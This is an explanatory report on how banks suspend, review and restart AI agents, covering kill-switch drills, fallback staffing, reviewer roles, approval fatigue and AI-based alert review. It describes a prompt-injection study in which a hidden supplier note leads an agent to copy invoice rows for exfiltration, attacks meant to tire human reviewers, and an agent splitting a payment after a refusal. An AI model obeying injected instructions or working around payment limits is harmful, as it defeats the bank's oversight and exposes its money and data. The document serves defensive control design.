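A bank should stop no more than the evidence justifies. If a suspicious invoice arrives and the agent has not acted on it, the bank can set aside that invoice and others from the same sender while the agent keeps working. It should suspend the agent if the agent itself has done something wrong, such as copying the false account number into a supplier record. Under this rule, the bank in our example would block only the 16 emails. The rule works only if each agent has its own credentials.

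The bank can limit the effect of a faulty rule by applying each new rule to a few agents first and by capping the number of suspensions one rule may cause. For example, if a rule has suspended three agents within ten minutes, the controller could call a person and stop suspending agents based on that rule alone. An attack on many agents would look much the same as a faulty rule at first, so the gateway should meanwhile hold payments and outgoing messages from every agent the rule flags. This keeps money and data inside the bank in either case.

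The second reply is to decide in advance what state each agent should leave behind when it is suspended. For the invoice agent, the safe state is that no new payment goes out and the queue stays on hold. For an agent that releases fraud holds, keeping every hold would be a bad choice because customers could not use their cards, and releasing every hold would be just as bad. The bank might instead let fixed rules release small payments to familiar shops and leave the remaining holds to its staff. A lending agent should leave unfinished applications open rather than refuse them.

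In the part of its response to the FSB on circuit breakers, JPMorgan Chase says firms should consider keeping the ability to halt, suspend, constrain or override an agent, or to revoke its access. For riskier or more independent agents, the bank says firms should also plan for cases where the agent cannot complete a task safely, a system it depends on is unavailable or unreliable, or continuing would make earlier errors worse. Where appropriate, the agent should be able to pause, return to a known safe state, hand over its work or end it without losing data.

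JPMorgan Chase also wants firms to assess whether an agent can recognise that conditions have deteriorated and avoid repeated retries. If the payment system stops responding, the invoice agent should notice and wait instead of sending the same request 50 times. This would prevent many suspensions, but it depends on the agent behaving well, so the gateway should also limit the number of retries.

Its escalation boundaries apply earlier, at the point where an agent should stop, ask for confirmation or leave the decision to a person. JPMorgan Chase would set them according to an action's consequences, reversibility and sensitivity, and whether it affects people outside the bank. A change to a supplier's account number is risky by all four criteria, so the invoice agent would have to ask before making it. The three records in the example would then have stayed correct, and the suspension might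 not have been necessary.

According to the response, people cannot review everything when many agents work together. It recommends preventive controls and automatic escalation alongside human approval, but gives no figures for how quickly JPMorgan Chase can stop an agent or how often it has had to.

### A fallback process that can cope

The third answer is to have someone or something else ready to take over the work, both when the agent fails completely and when it merely performs badly. *An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, an article from the security company Indusface, notes that the continuity plans in the Reserve Bank of India's draft must cover both cases.

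Whether staff can do a suspended agent's work by hand depends on the volume. If the invoice agent handles 40 invoices a day and a clerk needs ten minutes for each, one person can do the job in just under seven hours. If an agent reviews 20,000 fraud holds a day and a person needs three minutes for each, the work would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. Keeping that many trained people on standby is impractical, so this agent's fallback has to be largely automatic.

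A second AI agent brought in to replace a suspended one may share its fault. Stephen T argues that an agent and the agent monitoring it may both miss the same new type of fraud if they use the same or similar models, and the same reasoning applies to a replacement. JPMorgan Chase recommends looking at everything an agent depends on, including its model supplier, tool servers, data sources and connections to other systems. If the invoice agent stops because someone has corrupted the supplier database, neither a second agent nor a clerk can safely use that database, so the fallback process would need a clean copy.

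A clerk who has not paid an invoice by hand for two years may no longer have the right login or remember which checks to make. The bank can prevent this by giving clerks a few ordinary invoices to pay by hand each week. It should also keep their permissions active and make sure they can read the instructions for manual payment when the agent's systems are down.

### How to test the stop

A stopwatch on the gateway is not enough to check the time limit that Stephen T proposes for deactivating an agent. This table shows what a drill with the invoice agent might find:

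| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | The duty manager orders the suspension |
| 14:20:02 | The gateway refuses the agent's next call |
| 14:20:06 | The payment system holds the agent's queue |
| 14:20:15 | The identity system revokes the agent's login |
| 14:21:40 | The controller pauses the last sub-agent |
| 14:35:00 | The document store stops accepting the agent's last token |

The stopping time in this drill was 15 minutes, the time full revocation took, rather than two seconds. If the bank's limit is five minutes, the agent has failed the drill. The bank could then shorten the life of its tokens, or make the document store check with the identity system that a token is still valid.

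A credential may still work after the bank receives a message that it has been revoked. To check, the bank can save a copy of each live token before the drill and try to use it afterwards. Suppose the two copies of the invoice agent and one sub-agent each have a token and can reach four systems. A test program tries each token on each system, making 12 harmless requests, such as reading an invented invoice, and the systems should refuse them all. The requests must go directly to each system from a machine that can reach it, because the gateway might block requests that the systems themselves would still accept.

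The list of systems may be incomplete. The bank should compare it with several months of access logs, which may show that the agent also used an old, forgotten file server. After the drill, the bank should search the same logs and the payment ledger for any agent activity after the cut-off time.

The automatic part of this test takes little effort, so the bank can repeat it whenever the agent receives a new tool or credential. People also need practice. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, told American Banker that the hard part is having a rehearsed plan that settles who has the authority to act, what triggers the stop, what the fallback is, and who informs the regulator and the customer. He also insists on testing the switch on the bank's live systems.

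A production test carries some risk, so the bank can begin by suspending one copy of the agent at a quiet hour, with clerks standing by. Later drills should be harder and could start at night, include a queued payment and a busy sub-agent, or take place while the agent's owner is on holiday. Almost any team can manage for ten minutes, so the fallback process should run long enough to show whether it can keep up.

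A test can also cause losses if its data stays in use afterwards. According to the SEC, Knight Capital tested its disaster recovery over a weekend in October 2011, ten months before its August 2012 trading failure. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. After a drill, the invoice agent's bank should delete the test invoices, cancel any test payments and confirm that the supplier records are back to normal before real work resumes.

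## Who reviews a flagged session, and who may restart the agent?

A bank should let one person stop an agent but require two to restart it. The person responsible for the agent should not be the only one who reviews its flagged sessions. The first reviewer has to understand the agent's task, be on duty when the alert arrives and be free to find fault, and few existing departments have people who meet all three requirements. Reviewers miss a lot even with complete records, so the bank also has to check their work.

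### Five roles

The table shows how a bank might assign the roles for the invoice agent. (All figures and cases about this agent and its bank are illustrative.)

| Role | Who it might be | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Head of accounts payable | What the agent may do, and whether it is worth its risks |
| First reviewer | Trained member of operations staff | Whether an alert is a false alarm or needs investigation |
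| Specialist investigator | Fraud or security analyst | What happened, why, and how far it spread |
| Person who may stop the agent | Duty manager or any first reviewer | Whether to suspend the agent now |
| People who may restart it | The owner and an operational risk manager, together | Whether the agent is safe to use again |

One person can hold several roles. For instance, a first reviewer should be able to stop the agent, because looking for a duty manager wastes time. The owner, however, should not decide whether an alert is a false alarm. The owner's clerks have to do the agent's work while it is suspended, which gives the owner a reason to dismiss the alert. An engineer who wrote the agent's instructions should not decide whether they caused the incident either.

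JPMorgan Chase separates accountability from oversight in its response to the FSB. Accountability means an identifiable person owns the agent, its approved use and its controls. Oversight covers how a bank monitors, challenges and intervenes. The head of accounts payable can therefore remain accountable for the invoice agent while someone else reviews its sessions.

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a committee that shares this authority tends to stall when speed matters most. They want banks to name a person who can take a faulty system offline. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, the company behind the survey of bankers, but their point is sound. They add that the named person has no real authority if a supplier runs the system and the contract doesn't let the bank stop it, which older software contracts typically don't.

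In some countries, naming the person responsible also has legal consequences. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed IT migration, because he had not done enough to ensure a supplier was ready. EU banking law now also calls for statements of senior managers' individual duties, and Singapore has guidelines with a similar aim. The United States has no general equivalent, although its bank regulators can act against individuals.

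None of these regimes appears to have special provisions for AI agents. If accounts payable owns an agent, technology staff run it and an outside company supplies it, the bank has to decide whose statement covers it, or it may be left out of all of them.

### One person to stop, two to restart

In the earlier cost example, needlessly suspending every copy of the invoice agent costs €800, while a justified suspension prevents €50,000 in losses. If a duty manager had to find a second person before suspending the agent, a fraud could continue in the meantime. A mistaken restart would expose the bank to the €50,000 loss again, but waiting an hour for a second approver costs little as long as clerks are paying the urgent invoices.

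A second approval helps only if the second person does some independent work instead of simply countersigning a colleague's conclusion. If each approver overlooked one fault in five and their mistakes were unrelated, both would overlook the same fault in one case out of 25. The bank can encourage independent work by giving the approvers different things to check. The owner confirms that staff have corrected the cause and accounted for unfinished payments, while the risk manager reads the investigator's findings and the test results. The bank's register of agents should require approvals from two human logins before a suspension is lifted.

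Every hour that an agent that releases fraud holds is suspended affects customers, so the bank needs two restart approvers on call day and night.

Banks should not punish staff for suspending an agent if the suspension turns out to be unnecessary. A reviewer who expects a reprimand will wait until they are certain, and by then the money may be gone.

### Where to place the first review

Banks usually divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the business that takes the risk and controls it day to day. The second line, risk management and compliance, sets standards and challenges the business. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board. The RBI draft applies this structure to models, with the model's owner in the first line and independent validators in the second.

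The security operations centre, which watches the bank's systems for attacks, usually does first-line work but doesn't belong to the business that owns the agent.

| First review by | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The business | Knows the suppliers, the contracts and the month-end routine | May excuse its own agent; often works office hours |
| Security operations centre | Works round the clock; recognises intrusions and stolen credentials | Cannot easily tell an odd invoice from a forged one |
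| Compliance | Independent of the business; knows the financial-crime rules | Often works office hours; would be testing a control that it runs itself |
| Dedicated team | Learns how agents fail; can be independent of their owners | Expensive; has less knowledge of each task |

Suppose an alert concerns a supplier's new account number. A security analyst sees a valid login, a permitted tool and a known supplier. A clerk may remember that the supplier merged with another company in November, but may not notice that someone has used the agent's token from an unfamiliar server.

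Staffing a new team around the clock is expensive. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes nearly six employees if each works 220 seven-hour days a year. A bank with only a few agents should therefore let trained business staff review alerts in office hours, provided they don't report to the agent's owner. At night, the security operations centre can confirm that the stop has worked and keep doubtful payments on hold, leaving the invoice to someone who understands it.

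A bank with hundreds of alerts a day has enough work for a dedicated team and can recruit some of its members from the business. Under either arrangement, compliance can re-examine a sample of decisions, and internal audit can test whether the whole process works.

### 500 alerts a day

The bank in the threshold example receives about 500 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 125 hours, which requires about 18 reviewers working seven hours each. If alerts arrive every day of the year, the bank needs about 30 reviewers in total to allow for weekends, holidays and illness.

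*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) similarly estimates that about 255 alerts a day would occupy 12 to 14 analysts, assuming 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. These assumptions are also hypothetical. The simple rules that the paper uses for comparison would raise about 533,000 alerts a day, far too many for any plausible team to review.

Triage, which means sorting alerts by urgency before anyone reads them in full, reduces the work. In the earlier example, the 100 highest-scoring alerts contained four of the 4.5 harmful sessions that the detector caught on an average day. The bank could suspend agents only on those alerts, review them fully and check the rest briefly:

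| Work | Sessions per day | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of the highest-scoring alerts | 100 | 15 | 25 |
| Brief check of the other alerts | 400 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Full review of a sample closed after a brief check | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Second approval of restarts | 100 | 3 | 5 |
| Full review of random unflagged sessions | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | | | 53.3 |

Triage takes eight reviewers a day instead of 18, but they may miss more harmful sessions. The 400 lower-scoring alerts contain on average one harmful session every two days. If a brief check misses half of what a full review would catch, the bank overlooks one more harmful session every four days. At €60 an hour, triage saves about €4,900 a day on these alerts, so it is worthwhile only if each additional miss costs less than about €20,000. That is plausible if most of the money has already gone by the time a reviewer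 opens the session. If a full review could still save the whole €50,000, the bank should pay for more reviewers.

Grouping alerts saves time without this trade-off, at least when they have the same cause. If a new tool sets off 60 alerts, one reviewer can treat them as one case. Grouping can also expose a fraud that a reviewer would miss when reading alerts one at a time, such as three suppliers whose bank details all change to the same account on one day. But a reviewer might read one harmless session and close the other 59 unread, missing an attack among them. Before anyone closes a group, a program should pick out the sessions with unusual amounts or new accounts for separate review.

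The bank should sample alerts that reviewers have closed, because escalated alerts get a thorough examination anyway. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) similarly concludes that people should sample the matches a language model dismisses when it checks customers' names against sanctions lists.

A daily sample of twenty random unflagged sessions will rarely include a fraud, but checking it helps reviewers find gaps in the records and everyday errors that no detector looks for, such as an invoice charged to the wrong department.

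### What reviewers miss

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the invoice agent's work. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the detailed invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks a reviewer for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file with the earlier copying.

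Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
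| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals, but the benefit of arranging it better is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, the two displays each led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

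Bank reviewers are trained and have more than half a minute to judge a session, so they may do better than the experiment's unpaid volunteers. But harmful sessions are far rarer in banks than in the experiment, which makes the reviewers' task harder in one respect.

A convincing sequence of steps can mislead reviewers too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people worked with the agent on three set tasks, and 16 of 31 attempts ended in a wrong result. The researchers later built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the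 agent's process had looked reasonable.

The first reviewer of an invoice payment should therefore check whether the money went to the account on file, and who last changed that account, before reading the agent's explanation.

People don't always read a full record even when they have one. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes what appear to be the same interviews and reports that, in practice, the developers oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb.

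Human review becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a control that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th harmless request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so the second control may be less safe. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers may over-trust automated results and eventually lose the skills they need to challenge them. These problems can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure reveals them.

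According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have both told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The document also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out. A bank should therefore never release a held payment merely because the queue is too long for anyone to review it.

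Banks already have such queues in their anti-money-laundering work. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats industry estimates that more than 95% of those alerts are false. These estimates don't measure investigators' mistakes, and public measurements of how often investigators wrongly close a genuine alert appear to be scarce, partly because few closed alerts are reviewed again.

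### How to detect rubber-stamping

JPMorgan Chase suggests reviewing approval patterns, which can reveal rubber-stamping, where people approve without really checking. The patterns may also show that reviewers keep releasing payments blocked by the same rule, which probably means the rule needs correcting.

More than 99% of the example bank's alerts are false, so even a careful reviewer would clear nearly all of them. A high clearance rate by itself is therefore weak evidence of careless review. There is stronger evidence if a reviewer closes sessions in 20 seconds, never opens the invoice or gives the same reason every time.

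The bank can directly measure how often reviewers miss fraud by adding sessions with invented fraud to the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If it plants five a day for 20 days and reviewers miss 12 of the 100, the true miss rate is probably between 7% and 20%. Planted cases also give reviewers something to find, which may help them stay alert.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) shares this concern. Its June 2026 draft guidance mentioned decision fatigue as well as automation bias, and called for reviewers with enough expertise to challenge a model. The final guidance followed on 3 December. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the RBI still expects kill switches, regular reviews of output and measures to stop employees from relying blindly on AI. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party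 model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports additional requirements for AI that can start and carry out actions, including human oversight and checks on its output.

The final guidance is looser in other ways. It excludes purely rule-based tools and drops the ten-year retention period for records. Mint reports that the guidance sets neither a deadline nor a uniform standard for human oversight. Dhruv Garg, a lawyer quoted in ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026), had already complained that the draft left significant details to individual lenders. An Indian bank can therefore decide how many alerts one reviewer may handle in a day.

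### Can an AI do the first review?

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the first review of security alerts. Each system received one alert at a time, searched the recorded activity of a company network, and closed the alert or escalated it. Attacks had caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts. Five common approaches missed 40% to 70% of those 225, often because the model treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one approach, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

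The researchers then divided the work among three agents. One proposes a decision, a second looks for objections without access to the first agent's working context, and a third decides between them and requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

That miss rate probably makes the design look better than it is, because two types of web-server alert accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated only those two types would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The comparison between the approaches is more informative, since they all used the same model on the same alerts.

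An AI reviewer also needs access to evidence. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a model without retrieved evidence found 60% of the money-laundering alerts that deserved escalation, and only 31% of its escalations were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, rose from 0.41 to 0.59 when it could retrieve evidence. Without retrieved evidence, the model also cited policies that did not exist. A bank can use a simple program to check that every log entry an AI reviewer cites exists and contains the stated value.

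The main objection to AI review, as with replacement agents, is that a reviewer built on the same model may share the agent's weaknesses, so one forged invoice may fool both. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, a separate context helped even when every role used the same model. However, the test does not settle the objection, because the recorded attacks were network scans and similar intrusions, not attempts to deceive a language model.

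A model from another supplier would reduce the risk, though models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. It is safer to give the reviewer facts that the agent did not produce, such as the result of the payee-name check, and to leave out the invoice's text where possible.

AI can also help reviewers without making decisions itself. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a live system that flags money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money) and writes an explanation of each alert. The share of justified alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to 89%, and analysts said the explanations saved them effort. But the system also had a new detector, so the figures do not show that the explanations led to better decisions.

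At the example bank, an AI reviewer could take over the brief check of the 400 lower-scoring alerts while people check a sample of the alerts it closes. It should not close an alert that led to an agent's suspension, and it should never approve a restart.

From 10 July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation will also require meaningful human intervention in automated customer due diligence decisions. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* notes that if dismissing an alert counts as such a decision, a model that sends fewer alerts to people leaves less of the human intervention that the regulation requires.

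### Who may see the session?

The first reviewer rarely needs to see everything in a session. To judge a payment by the invoice agent, the reviewer needs to see the instruction, the tool calls and the rule results, and to know whether the account numbers match. The screen can show the last four digits of each account number and reveal the rest when the reviewer gives a reason.

Sessions also contain information about employees, such as a clerk's prompts, working hours and approvals, and checks for rubber-stamping add more. EU data protection law requires the bank to tell staff about this monitoring and to limit it to what the purpose requires. In Germany, the works council also has a say in systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. If the bank uses an AI system to evaluate its reviewers, the system will probably be high-risk under the AI Act, because Annex III covers the monitoring and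 evaluation of staff. An ordinary report of how long each case stayed open would not be high-risk.

If a session suggests a crime, the first reviewer passes the facts to the bank's financial-crime team and may never learn whether that team filed a suspicious-activity report. The written decision on restarting the agent should not mention such reports. The reviewer should also ask the financial-crime team before making even a routine call to a supplier to confirm an account number. The call is sensible if an outsider may have forged the invoice, but it could tip off a supplier that is itself under suspicion.

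Outside companies should see less than the bank's own staff. A security firm that covers the night shift can use the times, the agent's identity and the rule results to confirm that a stop worked, without opening an invoice. The supplier of the language model can usually investigate a fault with the request number, the exact model release and a test case with invented data.

If the bank uses an outside model as a reviewer, however, it sends the session itself to the model's supplier. The contract should state where the data go, how long the supplier keeps them and whether it may train on them. Duffus and May also recommend a right to be told promptly about incidents and changes to the model. Investigators need both kinds of notice because a fault that looks like the agent's may have begun with the supplier.

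### One suspension from alert to decision

At 10:02 on 14 December 2026, the invoice agent requests full payment of a €12,000 invoice. The checkpoint refuses because the payment exceeds the €10,000 limit. The agent reads the purchase order and, half a minute later, requests a €6,000 payment against the same invoice. The second request triggers the rule against splitting an invoice to get around a refusal, so the stop controller suspends every copy of the agent and clerks take over its work.

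The first reviewer opens the session at 10:10. The account number matches the supplier record, which nobody has changed for two years. The purchase order provides for two instalments of €6,000, one due that day and one on 13 January. She checks the order in the purchasing system, which the agent can read but not change, rather than relying on the agent's copy. She sees that a buyer approved the instalments on 2 November.

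This looks like a false alarm, but the bank suspends an agent at once for breaking this rule, so she passes the case to an investigator. The investigator searches the past three months for other invoices that the agent tried to pay in parts after a refusal, and finds none. At 11:30, he concludes that the agent followed a genuine agreement. Its first request exceeded the limit because it had not read the purchase order beforehand.

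The team that maintains the rules adds a narrow exception to the faulty rule. A part payment may follow a refusal if its amount and date match an instalment that a person approved in the purchasing system before the session began. Restarting the agent without this change would leave the fault in place, and switching the rule off would let the agent split any invoice. The rule that adds up payments against one invoice needs the same exception, or the checkpoint will refuse the second instalment in January.

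The team replays the agent's last 2,400 invoices under the new rules. It also runs 20 invented attempts to split an invoice, some of which have a false instalment plan printed on the invoice itself. The new rules allow the genuine instalment and stop all 20 attempts. The risk manager, who had no part in writing the exception, approves it at 14:40. She and the owner then sign this decision:

| Item | Entry |
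|---|---|
| Case and scope | Session S-5603; all copies of invoice-agent-02, suspended from 10:02 to 15:00 |
| Trigger | Part payment after a refusal |
| Finding | False alarm; a buyer had approved the instalments on 2 November |
| Evidence | Both payment requests, the purchase order and its change history, the supplier record |
| Still unknown | Why the agent did not read the purchase order first |
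| Correction | Instalment exception in two rules; new standing instruction to read the purchase order before paying |
| Tests | 2,400 past invoices and 20 invented attempts; no wrong result |
| Unfinished work | Clerks paid 18 invoices, including the €6,000, under the original payment identifiers |
| Conditions | Daily limit of €20,000 for the first week |
| Approved by | Head of accounts payable; operational risk manager |

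The record needs an entry for what is still unknown because the new instruction may not fix a fault that nobody has explained. The lower limit reduces the bank's risk during the week it has to find the cause. The reviewer also sets a reminder for 13 January, when the second instalment will be the first live test of the exception, so that someone checks that payment even if it raises no alert.
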